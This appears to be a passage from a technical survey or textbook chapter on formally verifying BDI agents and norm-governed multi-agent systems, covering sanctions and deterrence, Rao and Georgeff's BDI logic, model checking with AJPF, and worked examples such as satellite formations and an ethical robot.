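The second property fails for the random agents because a punished agent may put its stick down. It then has no food and no sticks, which counts as good behaviour, so the organisation feeds it. The identical agents never undo their punishment, because they put their sticks down only after eating, but none of the organisation's rules require them to wait until then.

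Because of that habit, the sanction can also make the shortage worse, an effect that none of the three properties covers. If agent 2 in the identical group loses its food and then gets its second stick, it cannot eat, and under the printed program it will not put the sticks down until it has eaten. It keeps trying for ever, and with only three sticks on the table, neither of the others can eat either.

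Dennis and colleagues also found a mistake in the organisation. In an early version, an agent that reached for a stick another agent was holding got no reply. In some runs it then assumed it had the stick and reached for the other one, which broke the norm it was written to follow. They point out that this mistake would have been hard to find without access to the agents' beliefs. The property that revealed it is false for agents in general, so its failure with random agents would have looked like ordinary misbehaviour.

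Checking also seems to be faster with access to the agents. The third property took about an hour to check for each of the first two groups and 15 hours for the random agents, which try many impossible actions.

### Whether breaking the norm pays

None of the agents at the table considered the punishment before acting. A sanction is usually also meant to deter, and predicting whether it will requires an account of how agents choose.

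Suppose that uHelp allows Ben to refuse only if he is busy, and that the app detects a false excuse with probability p. Ben isn't busy, but refusing would save him trouble worth 3 to him. If the app finds out, he suffers a sanction worth 10. His expected gain from refusing is

3 − 10p.

With p = 0.2 this is 3 − 2 = 1, so Ben is better off refusing. With p = 0.4 it is 3 − 4 = −1, so he is better off helping. The two choices are equally good at p = 0.3. Doubling the sanction to 20 while leaving p at 0.2 also gives −1, so the designer can deter Ben with either a better monitor or a larger sanction.

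If Ben always takes the better option, his calculation removes steps from the transition system, as a norm does when everyone obeys it. At p = 0.4 his false excuses disappear, and at p = 0.2 it is the helping step that disappears. A model checker can then evaluate the response property on what remains. But the steps have gone because of what we assume about Ben, and small changes in the assumptions can bring them back:

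- If Ben minds the sanction as much as a loss of 16, refusing no longer pays at p = 0.2, since 3 − 3.2 is negative.
- If he believes that p is 0.35 when it is really 0.2, he helps.
- If getting caught also means that he has to help after all, his expected gain is 3(1 − p) − 10p, or 3 − 13p, and the turning point moves from 0.3 to about 0.23.
- If he doesn't calculate at all, the formula gives no prediction.

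The rules of the app are the same in all four cases.

When several agents choose, the best choice for one depends on the others, so the modeller needs a game. In *A Computational Model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, Montes, Osman and Sierra (2022) generate the game from the rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues developed the framework to identify what is common to situations where people interact under rules. In the computational model, the modeller uses the Action Situation Language to describe a situation, including who takes part, their roles, what each role may do and what follows from each action. A program expands the description into a game tree, in which each branch is a choice or a chance event. Once the leaves have payoffs, a solution concept identifies the choices that rational players would make. The best known is Nash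 equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

For example, let the rules say that Ana finds out about a false excuse with probability 0.4, that she may then report it, and that only a report leads to the sanction. Suppose that reporting costs Ana 1, because it is unpleasant. Leaving out whatever else Ana gains or loses, the rules produce this tree:

```
Ben helps                              Ben  0
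Ben refuses
    Ana does not find out (0.6)        Ben  3
    Ana finds out (0.4)
        she keeps quiet                Ben  3
        she reports him                Ben -7, Ana -1
```

We can solve the tree by working backwards from its ends. If Ana finds out, keeping quiet is better for her than reporting. Ben can foresee this, so he is certain to get 3 by refusing, and he refuses however large the sanction is. If the designer adds a rule that gives Ana 2 for a justified report, reporting brings her a net gain of 1. Ben then faces the sanction with probability 0.4, which lowers his expected value from refusing to −1, so he helps even though the new rule applies only to Ana.

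The method is mainly used for this kind of what-if analysis, in which one changes a rule, generates the game again and compares the outcomes. *A Computational Model of the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (Montes, 2021) presents an earlier version and includes a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a fishing game from Ostrom's work, and Robert Axelrod's norms game, in which players also choose whether to take the trouble to punish. When a game has more than one equilibrium, as many do, the solution concept only narrows down the prediction.

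The framework and the solution concept also tend to make different assumptions about how people decide. *Institutional analysis*, a chapter on Ostrom's frameworks, reports that they tend to assume bounded rationality, in which people pursue their goals with limited knowledge and attention, rather than an all-knowing, calculating optimiser. Standard equilibrium analysis assumes an agent much closer to that optimiser. Ostrom (2011), in *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, considers models useful when they are well tailored to the problem, and warns against applying them to situations that don't closely fit their assumptions. Equilibrium analysis may therefore suit a trading program written to maximise profit, but may not suit Ben's decision on a Saturday morning about whether to carry chairs.

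### Choosing plans with norms in view

A BDI agent uses its beliefs and goals to choose among plans it already has, so a model of the agent need not assume that it solves a game. Researchers have added norms to this choice in two ways, which lead to different predictions when an agent cannot obey every norm.

van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013), in *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, add a layer on top of the agent's own decision-making. Their example is a search-and-rescue robot that goes from room to room. When it joins a team, it has to follow a new norm, which is to tell the other searchers that a room has been surveyed before going to another. The programmers cannot build this in beforehand, because the next team may have different norms. Making it a goal is not enough either, since the robot might pursue the goal too late.

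The layer translates the norm into rules about single steps. While the robot still has to report, the rules stop it from going to another room. They also allow it to send the report even if none of its plans would have led it to. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that everything the agent then does complies with its norms. The proof also covers an agent that does nothing, because the agent stops when every available action would break a norm.

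Ben reaches this position if Ana asks at d = 1 while the no-refusal norm and the ban on helping a neighbour who is one help ahead are both in force. An agent with this layer would comply perfectly but never reply, so the response property would fail. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues define stricter forms of compliance that rule out such endings, but their mechanism does not guarantee this compliance, and they leave the choice of which norm to break for later work.

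*BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) describes agents that can choose whether to obey a norm. In its example, software assistants help a team respond to a flood. One plan is to isolate a high-risk area X, evacuate its people to an area Y, and send in emergency services from an area Z. A norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and isolating X makes the area next to it unsafe. The agent rules out only the versions of the plan in which Y is that neighbouring area, so it can still evacuate people elsewhere, whereas some earlier systems would have dropped the whole plan.

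If the agent cannot achieve its goal without a violation, it considers breaking norms selectively, a few at a time, and it may accept a violation that brings higher utility. At d = 1, such an agent could help Ana or refuse, depending on how it values the two violations. To predict its reply, the modeller has to know those values, as in a game, and also the agent's current beliefs and the plans in its library. The library can matter more than the sanction. If it contains no plan for moving chairs, the agent will not help Ana with them even at a detection probability of 0.4, where the utility calculation predicts that it will.

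## The logic of belief, desire and intention

People often settle a question once instead of deciding afresh each time it comes up. If Ana decides on Monday to borrow chairs from Ben for a party on Saturday, she doesn't compare borrowing with buying again on Tuesday. She thinks about when to ask him, and she turns down invitations that would keep her away on Saturday morning. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that because intentions settle questions in this way, they are states of mind in their own right, not just combinations of beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, summarise his view that intentions are partial plans, which an agent is committed to carrying out and which form part of the background to its later deliberation.

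Commitment makes an agent easier to predict. If Ana is committed, we need to know only what she intends and what would make her give it up, whereas if she kept every option open, we would have to redo her whole calculation for each day until Saturday. Rao and Georgeff built a logic for proving such predictions.

### Worlds that are trees

In this logic, a possible world is a tree of moments with a single past and a branching future. Unrolling a transition system from its starting state produces such a tree. The path operators A ("on all paths") and E ("on some path") apply inside a tree. Rao and Georgeff write them as "inevitable" and "optional".

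The agent may not know which tree it is in. At each moment, a belief relation picks out the worlds that the agent considers possible, and the agent believes φ if φ is true at that moment in all of them. Suppose Ana doesn't know whether Ben is busy today. In one of her belief worlds, he is free and may help or refuse when she first asks. In the other, he is busy and has to refuse at first, but he may help when she asks again. Let "helped" mean that Ben has helped Ana since Monday. Both worlds have a branch on which this becomes true, so Ana believes EF helped (he may eventually help). Both also have a branch on which he always refuses, so she doesn't believe AF helped (he will inevitably help).

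Rao and Georgeff compare this arrangement with a decision tree. The branches at a chance node, where the agent cannot influence the outcome, correspond to different worlds, while the branches at a decision node correspond to different futures within one world.

A second relation picks out goal worlds, and a third picks out intention worlds. Desires can conflict, so the logic uses goals instead. Goals are desires the agent has chosen that are consistent with one another and that it believes it can achieve. An agent has φ as a goal if φ is true in all its goal worlds, and intends φ if φ is true in all its intention worlds.

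A sub-world is a tree with some branches cut off and nothing else changed. Every belief world must have a goal world among its sub-worlds, and every goal world must have an intention world among its own. Ana's goal worlds might keep only the branches on which Ben helps before Saturday, whether she asks through the app or at his door. Her intention worlds might keep only those on which she uses the app. She then intends AF helped without believing it, as people often do. According to *Formal Methods in DAI*, a chapter on distributed artificial intelligence by Singh, Rao and Georgeff, one important constraint on intention is that what an agent intends should be consistent with its beliefs about what will happen, but the agent need not believe that it will succeed.

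### How the attitudes constrain one another

Rao and Georgeff add axioms that link the three attitudes to one another and to events. In the table, e is an action the agent can perform in one step. The formula does(e) means the agent tries e next, and done(e) means it has just tried e, successfully or not.

| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
| The agent believes that its goals are possible | GOAL(EF φ) → BEL(EF φ) |
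| What the agent intends to be possible is also a goal | INTEND(EF φ) → GOAL(EF φ) |
| The agent tries any single action that it intends to do now | INTEND(does(e)) → does(e) |
| The agent believes that it has the goals it has | GOAL(φ) → BEL(GOAL(φ)) |
| The agent believes that it has the intentions it has | INTEND(φ) → BEL(INTEND(φ)) |
| The agent has its own intentions as goals | INTEND(φ) → GOAL(INTEND(φ)) |
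| The agent notices what it has done | done(e) → BEL(done(e)) |
| No intention lasts for ever | INTEND(φ) → AF ¬INTEND(φ) |

The first two rows show typical cases of more general axioms, which also cover other claims about what is possible but not claims about what is inevitable.

Because of the first row, which Rao and Georgeff call strong realism, the logic can't represent an agent who intends something while suspecting that it may be impossible. Suppose Ana thinks that Ben may have moved away. One of her belief worlds then has no branch on which he helps, so she doesn't believe EF helped, and under the first two constraints she can't intend it. Rao and Georgeff mention that other links between beliefs and goals suit other purposes.

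The constraints also do not determine whether Ana forms the intention. Rao and Georgeff set the formation of intentions aside, and their axioms allow an agent to do things it never intended. A prediction in this logic therefore has to start from an intention the agent already has.

### Three ways of keeping an intention

An agent's later behaviour depends on when it may give up an intention. Rao and Georgeff define three commitment strategies for an agent that intends φ to come about inevitably. In the formulas, p W q means that p stays true until q becomes true, or forever if q never does.

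```
Blind:          INTEND(AF φ) → A( INTEND(AF φ) W BEL(φ) )
Single-minded:  INTEND(AF φ) → A( INTEND(AF φ) W (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(EF φ)) )
Open-minded:    INTEND(AF φ) → A( INTEND(AF φ) W (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(EF φ)) )
```

If Ana is blindly committed, she keeps the intention until she believes that Ben has helped. If she is single-minded, she may also give it up once she no longer believes that he might. If she is open-minded, she may give it up once his help is no longer one of her goals, perhaps because she has called off the party. An open-minded Ana may also give up the intention whenever a single-minded Ana may, because she can't keep a goal that she no longer believes possible.

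An agent believes something only if it is true in all of the agent's belief worlds, so "no longer believes that he might" includes the case where Ana merely has doubts. A rumour that Ben may have moved away is enough to release a single-minded Ana from her intention, even if she thinks he probably hasn't.

Blind commitment has the odder consequence of restricting what Ana can learn as well as what she does. While she intends AF helped, the constraints require her to believe EF helped, and blind commitment requires her to keep the intention until she believes that she has been helped. Until then, she must keep believing that Ben may still help, even if she learns that he has emigrated.

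An agent can also mix the strategies. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in agents that are open-minded about their ends and single-minded about their means. If Ana is such an agent, she may decide that she doesn't need chairs after all. But as long as she wants them and believes that Ben may lend them, she won't switch to buying some.

### What commitment predicts

For a blindly committed agent, Rao and Georgeff prove

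INTEND(AF φ) → AF BEL(φ).

In words, if an agent intends that φ inevitably come about, then on every path it will eventually believe φ. Under blind commitment, the agent on any given path either comes to believe φ or keeps the intention for ever. The last constraint in the table rules out keeping it for ever, so the agent comes to believe φ.

Under the other two strategies, an agent such as Ana may give up its intention before it believes φ to be true, so the prediction needs another premise. For a single-minded agent, the premise is A(BEL(EF φ) W BEL(φ)), which means that the agent keeps believing φ to be possible until it believes φ to be true. For an open-minded agent, it is A(GOAL(EF φ) W BEL(φ)), which means that the agent keeps φ as a goal until then.

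So far the conclusion concerns only what Ana believes. Suppose the app wrongly tells her that Ben has left the chairs outside her flat. She believes he has helped, drops the intention and stops asking. This is consistent with the theorem, but she has no chairs. To get from AF BEL(φ) to AF φ, Rao and Georgeff assume that BEL(φ) → φ, which means that whatever the agent believes is true. They call such an agent competent, and they admit that real agents can hardly meet this standard for beliefs about the future. For the proof, it is enough that Ana is right about "helped" when she comes to believe it.

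Some verification methods deliberately leave out the real world. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) checks only the choices that an agent makes given its beliefs. This can establish whether the agent would decide as a human operator would, given the same sensor information, but not whether its actions would achieve the intended result.

The theorem depends heavily on the constraint that no intention lasts for ever, so it does not show that persistence alone brings success. Blind commitment by itself allows the endless refusals of the 19-state model, since Ana keeps her intention throughout. With the constraint added, endless refusals are possible only if she comes to believe, wrongly, that Ben has helped. If her beliefs are also correct, the axioms contradict the model, so the model cannot include a competent, blindly committed Ana who intends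 AF helped. Like strong fairness, the constraint removes the refusal loop by assumption, without giving Ben a reason to change his mind.

Rao and Georgeff themselves point out two weaknesses. Their proof doesn't use the link between intending and acting, so it would hold even if Ana never asked. The agent also has no control over the extra premises for the weaker strategies. They therefore prove a further theorem about a single-minded agent that does only what it intends. The agent must also preserve its beliefs: if it expects φ to remain possible after an action, it still believes this once it has acted. If Ana is such an agent and Ben refuses her request, she still believes that he may help next time. She will eventually believe that he has helped, and if she is competent, he will have done so. This makes the prediction depend on what she does, but it assumes that nothing happens that she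 didn't expect, and the proof still relies on the constraint that no intention lasts for ever.

In *Formal Methods in DAI*, Singh and colleagues favour theories of intention in which an agent can persist for ever and still fail. They criticise Cohen and Levesque's earlier theory for making persistence sufficient for success. In their view, an agent must also act on its intentions and have know-how, meaning that it can force the result through its own actions and knows at each point which action to take. Someone who can dial every combination on a safe is able to open it, but doesn't know how to unless they know the right combination. In the 19-state model, Ana lacks the know-how to get help because Ben can refuse no matter what she does. If Ben obeys the no-refusal norm and Ana knows that he does, she can get help by asking once whenever the app lets her.

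### Entailment and model checking

We can use this logic to ask whether a specification entails a property, so that every agent that fits the specification has it, or whether a particular model has the property. The result that blind commitment leads to belief answers the first kind of question, so it covers even agents that nobody has built yet. A specification may fail to entail a property that many of its models have. For example, single-mindedness doesn't guarantee that Ana will ever believe she has been helped, but she will believe it in a model where she never doubts that Ben may help.

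A specification entails a property if the specification and the negation of the property cannot be true together. In *Decision procedures for BDI logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1998) use tableaux to test this for a family of BDI logics. A tableau procedure tries to build a counterexample. It breaks each formula into what must hold now, what must hold at the next moment, and what must hold in the belief, goal and intention worlds, and it adds nodes to satisfy these requirements. It then deletes every node that contains a contradiction or requires something to become true later that never can. If no remaining node contains both the specification and the negated property, there is no counterexample, so the specification entails the property.

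For a blindly committed Ana, a counterexample would need a path on which she intends AF helped and never believes that Ben has helped. Blind commitment puts the intention into every node on that path, but the constraint on lasting intentions requires a node without it. These requirements contradict each other, so the procedure rejects the path and the prediction follows. If a premise is missing, a counterexample survives and shows which one. Without the constraint, the path survives as a loop in which Ana keeps her intention and Ben keeps refusing. If we keep the constraint but make Ana single-minded, a different counterexample survives, in which she stops believing that help is possible and gives up.

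Rao and Georgeff prove that their procedures are no more complex than those for the underlying temporal logic. For a logic built on CTL, the worst-case time is therefore exponential in the length of the formula. Bulling and Hindriks report that the problem is in PSPACE for the linear-time version. They still consider some of the better-known agent logics too complex to use in practice, and look for simpler fragments.

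Model checking needs an additional input, the model itself, but it can take much less computation. Rao and Georgeff (1993), in *A Model-Theoretic Approach to the Verification of Situated Reasoning Systems*, prove that it takes linear time for one of their logics and polynomial time for another. They presented this as encouraging for practical use. However, La Torre and Parlato (2020), in *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities*, point out that the polynomial algorithm allows each world only finitely many moments, which is enough for a decision tree but not for neighbours who may keep asking for ever.

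La Torre and Parlato remove this limit by describing each world as a finite transition system and each of the three relations as a finite automaton that reads the events so far. In their example, a robot can fetch beer from the refrigerator or open the front door. It doesn't know whether there is any beer or whether anyone is at the door, so it has four belief worlds. When it finds no beer, its belief automaton moves to a state in which only the two worlds without beer remain. The checker combines all the worlds and automata into one graph and labels its nodes as in CTL model checking. It labels a node BEL(φ) if every belief step from that node leads to a node labelled φ. The example satisfies the property that whenever the robot believes there is beer, it may still bring some back.

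The graph can become very large because each node has to record the current state of every world. If Ana considered ten versions of the 19-state model possible, there could be 19^10 combinations, or about 6 trillion. The running time is exponential in the number of worlds, and the problem is PSPACE-complete even for the version built on CTL, whose ordinary model checking takes linear time.

Model checking can't replace the tableau procedure because, as Abuin, Bolotov and colleagues note, CTL satisfiability cannot be reduced to CTL model checking, although any procedure for satisfiability can also do model checking. Speed matters most if the agent itself uses the logic to choose its actions, since it needs the answer before its surroundings change. Singh and colleagues therefore consider the logic more practical for the designer than for the agent.

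### Omniscience, side effects and running programs

An agent in this logic believes every logical truth and every consequence of its beliefs, a problem known as logical omniscience. This is because the agent believes whatever is true in all its belief worlds, and the consequences of those truths are true there too. The same holds for goals and intentions. Suppose Ana knows that Ben works every Saturday until Christmas, and that he can bring the chairs only on the day of the party. If she is single-minded, the logic has her drop the intention at once, because her beliefs imply that he can't help, whereas a real Ana may go on asking until she puts the two facts together.

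Each of the ways around this problem has a drawback. Rao and Georgeff mention a weaker semantics that gives up the rules responsible for omniscience, but they keep the standard one. Another approach stores an agent's beliefs as an explicit list of sentences, so the agent believes only what is on the list. Singh and colleagues point out that the theory then no longer supports natural inferences between attitudes, such as from intentions to beliefs. They also suggest treating the logic as a high-level description, which is bound to be inaccurate about how an agent actually reasons. That defence is reasonable if the agent has time to draw the relevant conclusions, but weak if the prediction depends on how quickly Ana notices something.

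The side-effect objection is that an agent need not intend every consequence it foresees. Someone having a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt, but doesn't intend the pain. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, every goal world is also a belief world, so whatever the agent believes inevitable becomes a goal. They can avoid this for persistent goals, but only if the patient at some time stops believing that the filling will hurt. Rao and Georgeff require each belief world to have a goal world inside it, but they also allow goal worlds that lie inside no belief world. If the filling causes no pain in one of these, pain is not true in all goal worlds, so the patient can want the filling without wanting the pain, even when certain that it will hurt. The patient can still use that belief in planning, for example by taking a painkiller along.

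This solution works by giving the patient a goal world that the patient considers impossible. It also covers only consequences that hold as a matter of fact. An agent still intends everything that follows by logic alone from what it intends, so the problem of omniscience arises here as well.

If Ana asks for help when the balance of favours, d, is 1, she may be certain that Ben's help will raise d to 2, yet intend only to get the chairs. The balance property fails whether or not she intends the increase, so checking what she intends is no substitute for checking what happens. If Ben's help somehow left d unchanged, Ana would be content if she wanted only the chairs, but would look for another way to raise d if she had intended the imbalance.

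For anyone verifying a real program, the most serious objection is that nothing in the program corresponds to the three relations. Ana's software assistant may contain a list of stored facts, but not a set of infinite trees, so it is unclear how to get the model from the code. La Torre and Parlato's automata make the relations finite, but a modeller still has to write them. Rao and Georgeff (1995) addressed the criticism that BDI logics have little relevance to practice. With Singh, they describe an interpreter that stores beliefs, goals and intentions directly as data structures. It checks whether each addition is compatible with the rest, and on every cycle it drops goals it has achieved and intentions it can no longer carry out. Agent programming languages go further and define beliefs, goals and intentions as parts of a program's state, where a checker can look them up.

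## Checking the programs of BDI agents

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster trace most BDI programming languages back to AgentSpeak, which adapted logic programming to BDI agents. One of its descendants, Gwendolen, runs inside AJPF, the model checker that Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer used for their agents at the round table.

### One program, seven cycles

A BDI program consists mainly of plans, and each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is an event, such as a new goal. The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs. The body lists the steps to take, which may be actions, changes of belief or further goals. In a notation close to AgentSpeak, Ana's program for getting chairs could be:

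```
P1  +!get_help : helped                   <- thank(ben).
P2  +!get_help : not helped, may_ask      <- ask(ben); !get_help.
P3  +!get_help : not helped, not may_ask  <- wait; !get_help.
```

The trigger `+!get_help` is the event of acquiring the goal, and `!get_help` in a body sets the goal again. Ana receives two facts from the app. The fact `helped` means that Ben has helped her since Monday, and `may_ask` means that nobody is waiting for a reply and d is at most 0, so she has not received more help than she has given.

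The interpreter, which is the software that runs the plans, repeats this cycle:

1. Perceive, by reading the current facts from the app.
2. Update the beliefs to match.
3. Pick an event that needs a response.
4. Select a plan that has this event as its trigger and whose guard is true. Its body becomes an intention, a stack of steps still to take.
5. Execute the top step, and discard the plan if that was its last.

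Suppose that d is 0, and that Ben refuses Ana's first request and agrees to her second.

| Cycle | Ana's beliefs | Event | Plan selected | Step executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | may_ask | goal get_help | P2 | ask Ben |
| 2 | none | none | none | set the goal again |
| 3 | none | goal get_help | P3 | wait |
| 4 | may_ask | none | none | set the goal again |
| 5 | may_ask | goal get_help | P2 | ask Ben |
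| 6 | helped | none | none | set the goal again |
| 7 | helped | goal get_help | P1 | thank Ben |

Changes of belief are events too, but Ana has no plans that respond to them, so the table leaves them out. Cycle 5 begins exactly as cycle 1 did, so if Ben keeps refusing, Ana repeats the first four cycles forever.

Even a program this short can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. The interpreter evaluates a guard only when it selects the plan. P2 asks in the same cycle, so `may_ask` is still up to date. If P2 wrote a message before asking, Ben could send his own request in between, and Ana would still ask even though the app no longer allowed it. As written, the program has no plan for answering Ben. If he asks first, he never gets a reply, `may_ask` stays false, and P3 keeps Ana waiting for ever.

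### "Believes" and "intends" as data

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, give the mental terms a meaning that a program can compute:

- Ana believes a fact if it is among her stored beliefs or follows from them by rules in her program.
- She has a goal if it appears in one of her intentions. The interpreter keeps no separate list of goals.
- She intends a goal if she has it and has selected a plan that can achieve it.

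If none of the three guards had been true in cycle 1, Ana would have had the goal without intending it.

This removes the problem of logical omniscience. Suppose Ana believes that Ben works every Saturday and that he can bring the chairs only on a Saturday. She won't conclude that he can't help, and will keep asking, unless the programmer has supplied a rule that derives this conclusion.

The code also shows her commitment strategy. P2 and P3 both end by setting the goal again, so she is blindly committed. A fourth plan with the guard `moved_away` and an empty body, placed before the others, would let her give up. Gwendolen provides some of this persistence itself, since an agent with an achievement goal keeps trying applicable plans until it believes it has succeeded.

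The property language of AJPF adds five operators to linear-time temporal logic.

| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| B(ana, f) | Ana believes f |
| G(ana, f) | Ana has the goal f |
| I(ana, f) | Ana intends f |
| A(ana, f) | the last action that changed the environment was Ana's action f |
| P(f) | f is true in the environment |

For example, ◇B(ana, helped) means that Ana will eventually believe that she has been helped. This must be true on every run, so one run of endless refusals makes it false. Each of these operators can contain only a single fact, so the language cannot express "Ana believes that Ben may eventually help" or "Ana believes that Ben believes she is ahead". Dennis and colleagues deliberately left out such nested claims because agent programming languages rarely implement a full logic of belief.

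### Translating the program or running it

One way to check an agent program is to translate it into the input language of an existing model checker. Bordini and colleagues translated a variant of AgentSpeak for the model checker SPIN. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) raises objections to this method, including that it checks an abstract version of the system instead of the implementation and that the translation is hard to understand. Each agent language also needs its own translation. Dennis and colleagues, who include Bordini, describe writing one as tedious and error-prone.

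AJPF instead runs the agent's interpreter inside the checker. It extends Java Pathfinder, a version of the Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point in a run and try a different branch. In this way it explores every random choice and every order in which parallel parts of the program can run. After each full reasoning cycle, AJPF checks the agent's data against an automaton that represents violations of the property.

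Details of the interpreter can make this search unnecessarily large. If Ana's interpreter counted its cycles, the state at cycle 5 would differ from the state at cycle 1, and the checker would never detect that the refusals form a loop. Dennis and colleagues therefore mark such counters so that the checker ignores them when it compares states. They also make it treat each stretch of Java code that doesn't affect the agents' interaction as one step.

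With this approach, checking programs in a new language requires an interpreter built from their toolkit, but no translation. They wrote an interpreter for SAAPL in about a week and one for GOAL in about two, and then checked a system in which agents written in SAAPL, GOAL and Gwendolen worked together. However, their GOAL interpreter implements a variant of the published language, and they have not proved the two equivalent.

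The approach is also slow. Yang and Holvoet, citing Dennis and colleagues, report that one property took 65 seconds to check in SPIN and 9 hours in AJPF, about 500 times as long. One property is little evidence for a general ratio, and the tools did different work, since SPIN checked a translated model while AJPF ran a whole interpreter. Dennis and colleagues attribute the slowness to both Java Pathfinder, which is not especially fast, and the extra layer that interprets the agent's data.

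### Every combination of perceptions

To run an agent, the checker has to supply its perceptions. If the agent controls a robot, these come from a physical world that nobody can model exactly. Fisher and colleagues propose a method that postpones most of the modelling:

1. Write or model the agent, and list its possible inputs and outputs.
2. Check the agent in an unrestricted environment, which may supply any combination of the inputs.
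3. Add what is known about the real environment as separate logical statements, and derive properties of the whole system from them.
4. If the agent changes, start again from step 1. If only the knowledge of the environment improves, redo step 3.

Ana has two inputs, so there are four combinations each time she perceives. The unrestricted environment is an over-approximation because it allows sequences that are impossible in reality, such as `helped` appearing and then vanishing. If the list of inputs is complete, whatever Ana does on all paths in this environment she also does in reality. For example, she asks only when she believes that she may, because P2 is the only plan that asks and its guard requires `may_ask`. The property "Ana eventually believes that she has been helped" fails, since the environment may never supply `helped`. Deriving it in step 3 requires the assumption that help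 eventually arrives if she keeps asking. This assumption then appears in the theorem, where Ana can see it and disagree.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* illustrates the method with a robot that searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person under rubble. At each perception, the checker tries both possibilities: the robot sees a person or it doesn't. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it eventually believes that it has visited every square. Three assumptions turn this into a theorem about the world:

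- The robot believes it sees the person exactly when both are in the same square.
- It believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person stays in one place.

Together they imply that the robot finds the person. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the robot may visit every square and miss them each time.

The method can also check the members of a team separately. A second robot lifts the rubble. AJPF checks that the searcher reports a person it has found, and separately that the lifter frees the person after receiving such a report. If every message arrives, these two results imply that the lifter will eventually believe the person is free. The checker never has to explore the joint states of the two robots.

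### Satellites in formation

The same paper applies the method to software that its authors had written for satellites in low Earth orbit without planning to verify it. Each satellite has to move to its place in a formation. It has thrusters along the x, y and z axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the satellite can switch to the other if one bursts. A conventional controller handles continuous quantities such as fuel pressure. A separate component turns these into facts such as "thruster x is broken", and a Gwendolen agent decides what to do.

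Because all sensor information passes through that component, the researchers could read the agent's possible inputs off its code. They then replaced everything outside the agent with a random source of those inputs. These are some of the results they obtained on a laptop with a 2.8 GHz dual-core processor.

| Situation | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thruster breaks | If planning succeeds and plans work, the satellite eventually believes that it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
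| Any thruster may break | If planning succeeds, the satellite eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Only thruster x may break | If planning succeeds, plans work, switching fuel lines repairs the thruster and no break forces the satellite to abort, it eventually believes that it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
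| The formation may change | If the other satellites always respond, whenever the leader believes they form a square, it will eventually believe they form a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

All four properties hold. The checker processed about 3.5 states a second in the second row and fewer than one in the last. The number of states therefore predicts the checking time poorly, because the time also depends on how much inference the agent's rules require to produce each new state.

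The most useful result came before these final runs. The researchers had already tested the software in simulation, with inserted hardware failures, and on satellites in a laboratory, which they physically moved off course. Model checking still revealed situations for which the agent had no suitable plan. In one, the agent had already aborted a manoeuvre when it learned that another thruster had broken. In another, it had repaired a thruster that then broke again. The researchers added plans for both, much as Ana's program would need a new plan for Ben's requests.

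Here too, the researchers did not check literally every combination of perceptions. They treated reasoning as instantaneous, so new information could arrive only when the agent acted, and the proof does not cover, for example, a failure during a long calculation. In the third row of the table of inputs, they left out breaks in thrusters y and z because the automaton for the full property would have taken too long to build. The table makes these restrictions easy to see.

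Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, consider a Mars rover that notices when one of its actions keeps failing, learns a new description of the action, and uses an automated planner to repair its plans. They assume that the agent generally needs verifying again after its plans change, but hope to find cases where it doesn't. The method of Fisher and colleagues suggests a case where the program doesn't need rechecking. If the checker allowed every possible perception after each action, the proof about the agent's choices doesn't depend on the action working. So if the rover's wheels deteriorate but its plans and possible inputs stay the same, only the arguments about the environment need revising. A repaired plan is a new program, which the old proof doesn't cover.

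### Safe as far as the agent believes

The usual safety property is □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens". *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* replaces it with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". The paper explains this formula as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is a weaker claim. An agent with no information about a danger satisfies the weaker claim but not the formula, because it believes neither that the danger exists nor that it is absent. In practice, the programs avoid this problem by using a positive fact such as `safe`, and the checker establishes that the agent takes a risky action only when it believes that fact.

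Neither version implies that the agent is safe. Suppose the app fails to record one of Ben's favours, so it calculates d as 0 when the true value is 1, and tells Ana that she may ask. She asks, Ben helps, and d reaches 2, which breaks the balance property. The proof about her program still holds for this run, because she asked only when she believed she was allowed to.

Fisher and colleagues accept this limit for two reasons. No model of the real world is precise enough to settle what an action will do, and they compare the agent to a person, whose behaviour we consider safe if they competently made the safest decision they could with the information they had. They think it is most important to rule out an agent that knowingly chooses a dangerous option. That matters when someone has to assign blame or repair the software after an accident, but it helps less in estimating how likely an accident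 is.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a robot that has to reach a target on a 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the middle. Two simulated humans start on the same side as the robot, and at each step each has a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The robot can block a human's way. Before the robot moves, a component called a consequence engine simulates each available action, predicts who would fall or collide, and rejects every action that is worse for the humans than some alternative. The robot then takes the remaining action that brings it closest to the target.

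Dennis and colleagues checked the engine by itself, with four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That makes 16 possible sets of outcomes for each action and 16^4 = 65,536 cases in all. AJPF established that the engine selects an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action, so the engine follows its priorities in every case.

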